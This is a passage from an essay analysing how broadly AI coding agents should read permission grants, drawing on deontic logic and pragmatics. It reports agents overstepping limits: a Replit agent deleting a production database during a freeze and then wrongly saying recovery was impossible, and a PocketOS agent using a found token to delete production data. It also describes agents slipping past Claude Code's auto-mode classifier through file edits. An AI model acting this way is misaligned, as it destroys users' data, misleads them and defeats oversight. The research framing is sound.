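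The test gives a surprising result when two bans overlap. Yablo imagines a commander who orders work on the commander's birthday, then orders work on Friday, and later lifts the Friday order. If the birthday falls on that Friday, the subordinate may stay home. The only thing wrong with staying home was taking Friday off when it was the birthday, and that implies taking Friday off. But we could also describe the offence as "failing to work on the birthday", which doesn't imply taking Friday off, since the birthday might have been a Tuesday. Under that description, the birthday order would survive. Yablo's rule therefore depends on how we describe reasons, much as the earlier rule depended on how we write the list.

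### Replies that reject part of the model

Nuffer (2015), in *What difference might and may make*, argues that Yablo's kind of subtraction fails. Nuffer and Yablo both treat "you may do A" as parallel to "A might be true", which withdraws an earlier claim that A is false. Nuffer rejects a condition called recovery, under which adding the withdrawn claim back restores exactly what people accepted before. For permissions, recovery would mean that permitting A and then forbidding it again restores the original sphere.

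Permissions may not behave this way. Suppose an agent has orders to open a draft pull request, and the developer then says that it needn't open one. If the developer later says "open one after all", recovery implies that it must again be a draft. Many people would think it was no longer settled whether the pull request had to be a draft. Recovery follows from Lewis's first two constraints, so if it fails for permissions, at least one of those constraints is wrong. Nuffer's alternative is to compare the facts that make the accepted propositions true and determine which of those facts are parts of others.

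Parsons denies that permissions enlarge the sphere at all. If a permission conflicts with an earlier order, the conversation becomes inconsistent, so the participants backtrack to a point where the permission would have caused no conflict and continue from there. If the commander says "work every day" and then "you may take Tuesday off", backtracking removes the first order completely. The duty to work on the other days returns as an implicature, because a commander who wanted to free the subordinate all week could have said so.

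Parsons offers no general procedure for choosing how far back to go. Suppose two detectives agree that A's alibi is sound, then that B's is, and then conclude that A or B must be guilty. Going back one step would reject only B's alibi, although they have no more reason to doubt it than A's. People plausibly deal with this by retracting specific remarks or negotiating, but that is less useful to an agent whose developer is unavailable.

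Other work drops the sphere altogether. In *Expressing permission*, Starr (2016) treats permissions as changes to an ordering of preferences, which also explains why new information can change what is permitted. In *Permission and possible worlds*, Fine (2014) argues that no possible-worlds account can be correct if permission statements are to guide action.

### "You may delete old branches"

Suppose that in the morning the developer gave the agent three instructions: delete no branches, leave colleagues' branches alone, and never force-push `main`. After lunch the developer adds, "You may delete old branches." The old branches are the local ones whose work is already in `main`, colleagues' two remote branches and, we assume, the local one with unfinished work. The `login-fix` branch is new.

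| Rule | What the agent may now do | Nearest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Union | Delete any old branch, and force-push `main` on the same afternoon | Broader than maximal |
| Smallest enlargement | Follow one exact course of events, which the rule doesn't identify | Narrower than minimal |
| Most similar worlds | Probably delete one merged local branch | Minimal |
| Least impermissible worlds | Probably delete one merged local branch | Minimal |
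| The developer's purposes | Delete the branches that the developer has no further use for | Reasonable |
| Striking out requirements | With a well-chosen list, delete any of the developer's own old branches, including the unfinished one | Maximal |
| Yablo's cancellation | The same, and perhaps delete the colleagues' old branches too | Maximal or slightly broader |

The union rule permits more than the maximal reading because it overrides explicit prohibitions, which the maximal reading leaves in place. Striking out requirements matches the maximal reading only if the agent first rewrites them. The developer said "delete no branches", and striking out that whole instruction would let the agent delete `login-fix`, which isn't old. The agent has to split the instruction into a ban on deleting old branches and a ban on deleting other branches, then strike out only the first.

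Yablo's rule protects `login-fix` without any rewriting, because deleting it is an offence that doesn't involve an old branch. The rule doesn't protect the unfinished work, because none of the morning's instructions mentioned it. Deleting that branch was wrong only because it broke the ban on deletions, which the developer has now lifted for old branches. The similarity rule would probably save the work, because it keeps the agent close to what was allowed before. Yablo objected that this rule lets cancelled commands keep having an effect, but here the effect is useful. However, the rule also leads the agent to delete only one branch when the developer wanted ten deleted.

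The colleagues' branches are a version of the birthday case. If the offence is "deleting a colleague's old branch", committing it implies deleting an old branch, so the permission cancels the ban, but if the offence is "changing a colleague's branch", there is no such implication and the ban stands. Yablo also leaves open how the sphere changes when authority is shared. On a team of four, the developer may have no right to lift that ban alone.

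*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) takes a more recent approach, deriving theorems that compare how much each rule covers when an agent receives rules one after another. A permission makes an exception to an earlier, broader ban. A narrower ban makes an exception to a broader permission, whichever came first. So the developer's permission overrides "delete no branches", but it wouldn't override "don't delete colleagues' old branches". Neither theorem applies to "leave colleagues' branches alone", because that ban also covers pushing to those branches and the permission also covers the developer's own branches, so neither is narrower than the other.

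### When nobody has forbidden anything

Most developers won't have given those three instructions. Lewis's game begins with every world permissible, so without earlier bans the agent could already delete any branch, and "you may delete old branches" would change nothing. The 2026 paper on changing norms assumes the opposite, which it calls prohibitive closure. Actions start out implicitly prohibited, and each permission makes an exception. The starting assumption can matter more than the choice of rule.

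Yablo offers a way to understand permission to do something nobody had forbidden. If a counsellor tells children, out of the blue, that they may climb trees to rescue kittens, the children still learn something. Yablo distinguishes what someone has forbidden from what breaks rules not yet announced. The children don't know the unannounced rules, and they learn from the permission that those rules don't forbid climbing after kittens. Formally, he suggests treating the permission as if a tacit ban came before it.

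An agent starting work on an unfamiliar project is in a similar position. If unannounced rules count, there may already have been an independent objection to deleting the unfinished branch, because deleting it would destroy the only copy of somebody's work. Yablo's rule would then give a narrower and more sensible result. But the agent would need to know the unannounced rules beforehand, and it can learn very little about them from the permission.

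An agent asked to "clean up old branches" deleted remote ones, and whether it was allowed to depends on how far the permission extended. Anthropic says auto mode would block the deletion because the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. None of these reasons is a ban stated beforehand. On the maximal reading, the deletion would count as permitted if nobody had stated such a ban.

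## The maximal reading: any way of doing the task is allowed

Some developers want an agent to go ahead unless someone has forbidden the next step. They run coding agents with permission prompts switched off, and the reasons several of them have given make a good case for the maximal reading.

### Why people delegate broadly

People delegate partly so that they can stop thinking about something. Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option turns off its requests for approval, which otherwise require a programmer to follow along and approve something every few steps. Willison (2025), in *Living dangerously with Claude*, writes that using the option "genuinely feels like a completely different product". Willison used it to have Claude Code get a newly released model running on unfamiliar hardware, and had breakfast while it worked. The job took 40 minutes and three more prompts. In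 an earlier post, Willison argues that constant approvals also make agents much less effective, because agents solve many problems by brute force.

Approving the steps in advance is hard too. In *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer describes writing templates with more than 80 patterns for acceptable commands and spending a week adjusting them. Permission prompts still appeared for chains of commands, such as one that changed directory, fetched from the remote and listed the new commits. The developer gave up and approved commands broadly. The problem may have been partly technical, since Claude Code checks each command in a chain separately, and changing directory can need its own permission. But even with perfect pattern matching, someone would have to predict which commands a task will need, and an agent often learns that only by running the earlier ones.

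Fisher, an engineer at the software company Granola, adds in *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode* that approval soon stops being a real decision. Fisher describes approving a script, then its first run, then a correction, then the next run, until clicking "approve" is automatic and the prompts' only remaining effect is that somebody has to sit at the keyboard.

Product documentation is more cautious. Anthropic calls the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option unsafe in most situations. Illinois Tech tells its users that the option suits scripted runs where nobody is present to approve actions, but only in an isolated, disposable environment, and lists a force-push among the risks. According to Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions* (2026), a vendor's guide from November, the mode still blocks anything on the user's deny list and asks about a few other actions, such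 as deleting critical folders. Because it allows everything else without asking, the mode is close to a software version of the maximal reading.

However, switching off the permission prompts doesn't itself grant permission. A developer who switches them off has chosen not to check each step, perhaps because they trust the agent to stick to the task. They can still object if it deletes a colleague's branch. A defender of the maximal reading also needs an argument about what the instruction allows.

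### From the end to the means

The natural argument is that whoever orders an end permits the means:

1. The developer has told the agent to achieve a certain end.
2. Anyone who orders an end permits the means to it.
3. This action is a means to that end.
4. So the developer has permitted this action.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise. It is partly right, because nobody could carry out an order if every means of doing so were forbidden. But the premise doesn't specify whether the order permits all means or only some.

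In its broadest version, the premise permits anything that would bring about the end. Work on instrumental obligation, which concerns what someone ought to do in order to reach a goal, suggests that this is too broad. Yan and He (2025), in *A logic for instrumental obligation*, combine a causal model with a ranking of outcomes. On their definition, someone ought to do something in order to reach a goal if they haven't reached it yet, the action would reach it, and no other action that would reach it has a better outcome. In their example, John wants to lose weight, and either exercise or pills would work. He ought to exercise because the pills have side effects.

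Yan and He define permission separately. A permitted action may be worse than another method, but it must be at least as good as not doing it. The pills seem to fail this test too, because Yan and He rank avoiding side effects above losing weight. In their model, a goal narrows the outcomes to consider but doesn't change how they rank. On this model, a git push that destroys a colleague's work is just as bad after the developer has asked for a push as it was before.

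Yan and He build on the philosopher Stephen Finlay, who gives the example "In order to evade arrest, Max ought to mingle with the crowd." This can be true even though nobody has given Max permission to evade arrest, because it only identifies a method that works. In the same sense, an agent might be right that it "ought" to use the release token to get a push through, and still not be allowed to.

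A narrower version of the premise permits only necessary means, and it follows from the definitions in standard deontic logic. An obligatory end happens in every acceptable world, so any step it requires also happens in those worlds and is therefore permitted. The derivation fails for a merely sufficient means, because the agent might reach the end some other way in every acceptable world.

This version is too weak for the defender because there are usually several ways to reach an end, so few particular steps are necessary. It is also doubtful when the only means left is one the principal never expected. If the developer's login has expired, the release token may be the only way to push. The derivation depends on the push happening in some acceptable world, but the developer might prefer no push today to a push with that token.

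The third version is the maximal reading itself, which permits any method that would do the task and that nobody has forbidden. I think it is the most defensible of the three because it lets the agent choose a method while leaving the principal's bans in place, and a few bans are quicker to write than 80 patterns.

Whether the maximal reading works depends on what counts as forbidden. If only stated bans count, an agent helping John could choose the pills, as long as nobody had mentioned side effects. If unstated interests also count, the agent has to work out what the principal would mind, which makes the maximal reading the same as the reasonable one. To keep the two distinct, a defender of the maximal reading has to rely on stated bans, and people aren't obviously better at listing bans in advance than at listing steps.

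### Replit: the agent broke an explicit ban

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the live production database. According to SaaStr, the database contained 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. heise online reports in *Artificial intelligence* that the app was a demo but the data was real.

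Lemkin had asked for help building the app and then declared a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the data during this "code and action freeze", despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

The maximal reading doesn't permit this deletion, because stated bans still apply under that reading. A broad reading of the task may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation. SaaStr says the biggest problem was that the agent had direct access to production data during development. The preview and the live app shared one database, which Lemkin hadn't expected. By this account, the agent ran destructive commands after its queries came back empty, then wrongly told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. Lemkin got the data back, and The Stack (2025) pointed out that Replit's documentation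 already described a rollback feature that covered database changes.

The incident is still a practical problem for the maximal reading, because only bans restrain an agent that follows it, and here repeated bans failed. Lemkin, quoted in the AI Incident Database, concluded that there was no way to enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit.

### PocketOS: the agent found a gap between the bans

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's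 hosting provider. It looked for an access token to do this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web domains, but a single request using it deleted the production database.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but it is less clear whether anyone had forbidden it. One of the agent's standing rules banned destructive or irreversible git commands, such as force-pushes, unless the user explicitly requested them, but deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent applied the rule by analogy, saying that deleting a volume is far worse than a force-push. That is sensible, but a maximal reader who counts only stated bans wouldn't make the analogy. According to Gizmodo, another instruction was apparently never to guess, and the agent admitted it had guessed that the deletion would affect only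 staging.

Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own diagnosis, which may be unreliable, but Railway's account agrees on the main point. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that nobody told the agent to delete a database, and that it treated deletion as a reasonable step toward fixing something unrelated. This is an example of the argument from ends to means.

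A broad reading was therefore one of several causes of the deletion. The agent was wrong about what the volume contained. The token gave access to everything in the account, and Crane says Railway gave no warning of this. Railway's API deleted volumes immediately, while its dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion. Crane considers Railway's failures arguably worse than Cursor's.

PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) quotes Crane confirming this. Abdelwahab says the deletion had only made the newer backups look unavailable.

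*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites both incidents as examples of agents doing more than users had authorised. But Lemkin's data would have been safe if the agent had obeyed his ban, whereas Crane's rules may not have covered the deletion at all. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the PocketOS deletion to unstated scope, since the user meant staging only and the instruction didn't enforce that limit.

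### The reply: limit the damage instead

A defender can answer that the main problem at both companies was access, and that teaching agents to read instructions narrowly is an unreliable fix. Fisher compares agents to new employees, who get accounts with limited rights and can run any script they like because the services they use refuse requests beyond those rights. Fisher's slogan is "auth, not approval", where "auth" means these enforced limits. In *Dangerously Skip Permissions*, a developer who keeps asking "Why am I the limiting factor here?" describes giving Claude its own user account, which can change files only in its own folders and shared ones.

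Willison recommends running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what it can reach, preferably on someone else's computer. The main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Interpreting the principal's permission narrowly offers little protection if the agent is following the attacker's instructions. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues likewise propose moving control into the filesystem, because frequent permission prompts burden users and block agents.

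Both vendors made changes of this kind. Replit now connects its agent's sessions to a development database separate from the live one. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced a 48-hour delay on deletions made through its API, so that a runaway script or "overeager agent" can't destroy data with one request. Crane also asks for narrower tokens, backups stored separately and confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself.

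These measures seem right under any reading, since they help when the agent misunderstands an instruction and when it gets the facts wrong. They are less convincing as a defence of the maximal reading, because credentials are rarely as narrow as the task, and people lose track of which ones are on a machine and what they can do, as Crane did. Restoring a database also doesn't undo the disruption to people who spent a Saturday without it.

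Fisher's comparison with employees also supports a narrower reading, because companies don't treat everything that an employee's account can do as permitted.

### What the maximal reading allows in the git table

The developer who typed "handle the git tasks" had forbidden nothing, so the maximal reading allows all twelve actions, including deleting the colleagues' branches and force-pushing over `main`. Rows 11 and 12 are again doubtful. If the failing hook and the token's purpose count as bans, ten actions remain, but the agent would have to interpret the team's intentions to treat them as bans.

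If the developer had instead said that morning to delete no branches, leave colleagues' branches alone and never force-push `main`, the maximal reading would exclude rows 5 to 8 and row 10, unlike the union rule. The maximal reading would still allow the agent to force-push `login-fix`, skip the failing tests and use the release token.

The wording of the task matters as much as the bans. Deleting old branches isn't a way of carrying out "push `login-fix`", so even a maximal reader would leave them alone. "Handle the git tasks" is much vaguer, so far more actions count as ways of doing it. A developer in a hurry therefore gives the agent more freedom than one who thinks about what they want, even though the hurried developer has probably thought less about what could go wrong.

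## The minimal reading: only what is named or needed

Under the minimal reading, an agent may take only the actions that the principal named or that the task requires, so a developer who says little grants few permissions. If the agent misunderstands the request, or wrongly believes that a colleague has abandoned a branch, it has fewer ways to do damage. Unlike the maximal reading, this one doesn't require the developer to foresee and forbid every bad step.

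### Least privilege

Computer security has long had a similar principle, called least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated in 1975. Under it, a program or user should have exactly the rights its job needs. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, note that researchers have spent decades measuring the gap between the rights people grant and the rights programs use, in systems from Android apps to cloud accounts.

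The reasoning behind least privilege, which is normally a rule about access, also applies to the minimal reading, which is about permission. An unneeded right can do harm if someone makes a mistake with it or an attacker gets hold of it. At PocketOS, an agent deleted the production database using a token for managing web domains that it had found in an unrelated file. A narrower token would have prevented the deletion, and so would an agent that assumed it had no permission to use the token.

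### A permission for one transfer

Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets people authorise an app to act on their account without giving it their password. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that these permissions cover a kind of action, such as "transfer", but not its details. A user who wants an agent to "transfer $100 to Bob" has to let it make transfers in general, and the bank doesn't know that the user meant only one payment of $100 to Bob.

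Finer permissions don't solve this. A bank would need a separate permission for each combination of amount and recipient, and some amounts aren't known until the task is under way, as in "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase". A spending cap doesn't solve it either. If the user says to pay $100, the agent shouldn't pay $499, but a $500 cap would allow it.

Their alternative, PAuth, treats the user's sentence as the authorisation. Suppose the user writes "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account":

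1. Chase's server receives the user's sentence and uses a language model to translate it into the call it should expect, which is a transfer to Citi of the Citi balance divided by four.
2. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi answers "$400" with a signature that records where the number came from, so the agent can't change it.
3. The agent asks Chase for a transfer. Chase accepts $100 to Citi. If the agent asks for $101, or names another recipient, Chase asks the user first.

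No permission remains once the task is finished. Sharma and colleagues compare this to an escrow company handling a house purchase. The buyer signs one contract, and the company can then make every payment the contract implies, but it can't wire more of the buyer's money a month later. In their tests, PAuth accepted all 100 ordinary tasks and blocked all 634 adversarial calls, which altered amounts, swapped tools or skipped conditions.

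Sharma and colleagues distinguish ambiguous requests from overly broad permissions, in reply to the objection that everyday language is too ambiguous to yield such precise permissions. "Transfer exactly $100 to Bob" is perfectly clear, but OAuth still has to permit every transfer. When a request is ambiguous, they suggest that the agent restate the task and the user confirm it, as a travel agent reads back an itinerary. They then assume that the task is unambiguous.

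This reply works as a case against OAuth, but it also shows how little PAuth can do with a loosely worded grant. A server trying to infer the expected calls from "handle the git tasks" would have to invent most of them. PAuth also relies on users reviewing each task carefully before they submit it, which our developer did not do. PAuth can enforce a minimal reading once someone has decided what the request means.

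### Auto mode's rule

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides whether what the user has said, however vague, authorises the agent's next action. Anthropic stated the rule in March 2026: "everything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise." An action can serve the user's goal and still fail this test. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a batch deletion, and "can we fix this?" is a question rather than an instruction.

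Auto mode would block the agents' actions in two incidents already described. In one, an agent asked to "clean up old branches" decided for itself to delete from the remote and wrote its own pattern for matching branches. In the other, an agent told to "cancel my job" guessed which job. The second block is stricter than the words "named or needed" suggest, since the agent couldn't cancel anything without settling on a job. Under Anthropic's rule, needing to pick one doesn't give the agent permission to guess.

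Many actions never reach the classifier, including searches and edits to files inside the project. The rest go through a quick yes-or-no filter with instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same material more carefully. The classifier compares the action with more than twenty block rules, then with a short list of exceptions, then with what the user asked for. When it blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to step in.

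The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or its tools' output. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that an agent's claim that the user "implicitly approved" something can't affect the classifier's decision. Leaving out the tools' output protects against instructions that an attacker has planted there. But without that output, the classifier can't check whether the agent found a job's number in a list or made it up.

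Claude Code's auto mode applies the minimal reading only to actions that look dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode runs everything without asking, with background safety checks, so a harmless step that nobody requested will usually go through. The `dontAsk` mode is closer to a strict minimal reading. It refuses anything that would normally need approval unless the user has approved that tool in advance, which suits automated scripts, where somebody already knows the steps.

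### How often auto mode misjudges consent

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases of overreach. It blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the overreaching ones. Since 17% of 52 is only nine actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones.

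In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated a loosely related remark, such as "Clean up the PR", as consent. Its main weakness is therefore that it sometimes departs from the minimal reading and infers permission the user didn't give. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks outweighed the benefits in every version it tried.

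In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately tested for this weakness with 128 prompts asking an agent to delete stale branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The prompts ranged from "cancel the stale job `job-dev-4812-a`" to "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Each test environment put the things the user had authorised next to similar ones the agent was supposed to leave alone. The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something.

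| Actions | Overreaching actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| All | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The file edits show how an agent can get past the classifier without trying to. When the usual command for cancelling a job was missing, the agent instead edited the file that listed the jobs. Anthropic exempts edits inside the project from the classifier because developers can review them later through version control, but later review does little to help if the file controls a running system. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which tested a Claude Code release from this autumn, reports that such edits still skip the classifier.

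The exemption can't explain the results for branches, because the agent used only git commands in those cases. The classifier still allowed 17 of 22 overreaching actions. It rarely flagged a command that deleted one specifically named branch, but it scrutinised commands that deleted several from the remote more closely. Ji and colleagues suspect that it reacts to how sweeping a command looks and doesn't check whether the user authorised that target. To check, it would need to see which branches exist and whose they are, and Anthropic's design withholds most of that information.

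Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately tested the boundaries of each grant. They also used one model and four artificial environments. The score depends on how they interpreted their own prompts. Some prompts omitted "my" and mentioned only "the stale jobs", yet the test still counted only the user's own jobs as authorised. A careful colleague would probably assume the same, but the wording also allows a broader reading.

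Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives newer figures. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, Anthropic strengthened it, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were malicious rather than overeager, so the 7% doesn't replace the 17%. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those where users approved actions by hand. The two groups of users may have differed in other ways, though auto mode also did better in a separate study with paid testers.

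Before the agent runs a command that could discard uncommitted work, the classifier now receives the repository's current git status, which shows what could be lost.

### When there is no smallest permission

The minimal reading assumes that we can tell which of two permissions is smaller. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, tested this on Microsoft's and Google's tables of what each permission allows.

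For any set of permissions F, let A(F) be all the operations it allows. F is sufficient for a task if A(F) includes every operation the task needs. F is smaller than another set G if everything in A(F) is also in A(G), but not the other way round. A sufficient set is minimal if no other sufficient set is smaller. A task may have more than one minimal set, because two sufficient sets can each allow something the other doesn't, and then neither is smaller.

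Suppose an agent needs to read some basic information about projects in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. Two permissions are minimal:

| Permission | Operations allowed | Services reached | Operations that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 10 | 144 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 27 | 61 |

A company might prefer `bigquery` if it worries more about leaks, because that permission gives access to fewer services, or the other one if it worries more about damage, because that one allows fewer changes. The agent can't tell from the rule "use the smallest permission that works" which worry matters more.

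Xu found no unique smallest set for 3.2% of the Google tasks. For Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to services such as Teams, the figure was between 29.8% and 33.3%, depending on the type of authorisation. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so these rates don't show how often a working agent would have the problem. The choice between minimal sets can matter a lot. One minimal set for editing a message in a Teams channel allows 6 operations, and another allows 265.

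Xu then asked six frontier models to choose. When the options included some that were plainly larger than necessary, the models picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. They did less well at choosing among the minimal ones. Xu compared the options by how many operations they include, how many of those change something, how many services they cover, and whether they include administrative powers. In 22.1% of the decisions, a model picked an option that another option matched or beat on all four measures.

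In a separate test, every option was minimal and the models saw only the permissions' names. All six models agreed in 39.8% of cases. They chose the option with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time and the one with the most 20.6% of the time. When Xu told them how many operations each option allowed, they chose the narrowest 79.9% of the time. Real agents compose their own requests instead of picking from a list, but the results suggest that two agents could both follow the minimal reading and end up with quite different powers. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permission.

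PAuth avoids this problem because it authorises individual calls instead of ready-made bundles. If we know which calls a task needs, the smallest permission is just those calls. But there is often more than one way to do a task. To get the repair into `main`, the agent could merge it locally and push `main`, or push `login-fix` and merge it through a pull request. Neither route includes all the steps of the other.

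This is awkward for the definition of the minimal reading. Either route would do, so neither is needed, and a strict reader told to "get the fix into `main`" would have permission for neither. We could say instead that the grant covers only the smallest sufficient route, but then Lewis's objection to the smallest enlargement applies, because the agent would have to follow one exact course that nobody has identified. A usable minimal reading has to let the agent choose among modest routes, and to choose sensibly, the agent needs some idea of which risks the principal cares about.

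### What narrowness costs

A narrow reader will sometimes refuse things the principal wanted. Sharma and colleagues built Ajar to measure both these refusals and the unneeded permissions that a safeguard leaves open. They used 97 tasks from banking, messaging, travel and office work. In one, an agent reads a landlord's notice and raises the user's standing rent payment to 1,200. Ajar then tests whether the safeguard would allow calls the task doesn't need, such as changing a different payment or checking the balance. The score runs from 0 if the safeguard refuses all the unneeded calls to 1 if it allows them all, with harmful calls counting for more. The table gives the results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the safeguards' decisions.

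| Safeguard | Unneeded permission left open | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | 0.30 | −3.4 points |
| AC4A | 0.11 | −35.1 points |
| Progent | 0.10 | 0 |
| CaMeL | 0.09 | −21.6 points |
| Permission Assistant | 0.08 | −11.3 points |

Auto mode was by far the loosest. It scored not much better than a simple list that permits the tools each task needs, however the agent uses them, which scored 0.36. It also interfered less than most of the others. The comparison is a little unfair to auto mode because Anthropic built it for coding, and because Sharma and colleagues could score it only on calls that its agent agreed to propose.

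The other four safeguards were about equally narrow, but they differed greatly in how much they reduced task completion. AC4A writes its rules once, before the agent starts, and agents using it completed far fewer tasks. Progent updates its rules as the agent learns what the task involves, and agents using it completed no fewer. One refusal at the wrong moment can make a whole task fail, so an agent that reads permissions narrowly has to judge correctly what the task needs, which it often can't do at the start.

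Auto mode blocked more actions when the stakes were higher, but it wasn't much more accurate. In tests by Ji and colleagues, it blocked 9.2% of authorised actions in low-impact settings and 34.8% in high-impact ones such as production systems. It still let through about three quarters of overreaching actions in the high-impact settings.

In March, auto mode blocked direct pushes to `main`, but Anthropic has since relaxed that rule. Later versions allowed routine pushes to the default branch. Anthropic says that since version 2.1.211 the classifier has allowed pushes to almost any branch of the project the agent is working in, not just the default branch, the agent's working branch and branches Claude created. According to Anthropic, force-pushes are still blocked, and the classifier separately judges pushes to branches with names like `production` or `release`. A likely reason is that most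 people who use coding agents want them to push. If so, the default now depends partly on what users generally mean, and less on what the particular user has said.

### What the minimal reading allows in the git table

"Handle the git tasks" doesn't name any action, so under the minimal reading the agent may do only what the task requires. Committing the repair (row 1) qualifies, because the agent has to commit it before it can push or merge it. None of the other rows clearly qualifies. The push in row 2 is necessary only if the developer wants the work on the remote, and the developer didn't say so. The merges, deletions and force-pushes are all optional.

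Rows 11 and 12 show a problem with the word "needed". If the hook fails and the agent can't fix it, skipping the hook becomes the only way to commit, and the release token could likewise become the only way to push. A minimal reader that counts these steps as needed would get permission for drastic methods when the ordinary ones stop working. Anthropic's rule avoids this flaw because the agent chose the flag or the token. The definition can avoid it too if "needed" means needed in circumstances the principal could have expected when giving the grant.

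Auto mode would allow more than the strict reading. Its current defaults allow the pushes in rows 2 and 4 but not the force-pushes in rows 9 and 10.

On the strict reading, the developer comes back from lunch to find one local commit. Nothing is broken, but a colleague waiting for the login fix still can't get it. A teammate given the same four words would almost certainly have pushed the branch.

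## The reasonable reading: what the principal would be taken to mean

A teammate would have pushed the branch even though "handle the git tasks" doesn't mention pushing. People regularly take a speaker to mean something broader or narrower than the literal words, and they mostly agree about what the speaker meant. Under the reasonable reading, an AI agent should interpret permissions the same way, so a grant covers what a reasonable agent in that context would take the principal to have meant. Philosophers of language have described how hearers work out what a speaker means, and courts have long had to decide what a person's words allowed somebody else to do.

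### How hearers fill in and cut down

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account in lectures in 1967, part of which he published as *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He treated conversation as a joint activity in which people normally contribute what its purpose requires at that point. He called this the cooperative principle and divided it into four groups of maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
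- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or have no evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Hearers work out what speakers mean by assuming that they are following these maxims. In Grice's example, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by says there is a garage round the corner. The driver concludes that the garage is probably open, even though the passer-by didn't say so, because the remark would be pointless if they thought it was closed. This is an implicature, the same kind of inference that some linguists use to explain free choice.

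Grice thought his conversational maxims also applied to practical help. If I am mending a car and need four screws, I expect my helper to hand me four, rather than two or six. If I am mixing a cake, I don't expect an oven cloth yet, although I may want one later. An agent can similarly do more than the principal wanted, or take a step that belongs to a later stage.

Hearers also interpret words more narrowly to fit the context. They take "Everyone has signed the card" to mean everyone in the office, not everyone in the world. "The" works similarly. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, Lewis proposed that "the cat" refers to whichever cat is most salient in the conversation, even if there are many others. "The git tasks" would then refer to the git tasks that currently stand out for both speaker and hearer.

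An agent should read verbs the same way. The philosopher John Searle pointed out that someone who obeys "cut the grass" by stabbing it with a knife, or "cut the cake" by running a lawnmower over it, hasn't done what the speaker asked. "Cut" has its ordinary meaning in both orders, and hearers infer the usual method from what they know about lawns and cakes.

Linguists disagree about whether this narrowing is part of what a sentence expresses in context or a further inference. Either way, the agent has to consider more than the dictionary meanings of the words.

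### The same instruction with and without an earlier conversation

Suppose that the developer has two more finished branches, `search-box` and `footer`. Just before lunch, the developer and the agent go through the three branches that nobody has merged yet. The developer says that all three are ready and that the testers are waiting to get them from the shared `main`, then types "handle the git tasks". The agent could reason as follows:

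1. Taken alone, the words could cover any git operation, and the developer can't want all of them.
2. The developer is presumably being cooperative, so the words should be enough to identify the tasks.
3. The only outstanding git tasks the two have discussed are the three merges.
4. The developer knows that the agent can draw this conclusion and has said nothing to prevent it.
5. So the developer wants the agent to merge the three branches and push the result to the remote `main`.

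The conversation widens the grant to cover a push to `main`, which affects the whole team, because the testers can't get the work any other way. It also narrows the grant to exclude deleting the old local branches, even though no work would be lost, because a developer who also wanted a clean-up would have needed to mention it.

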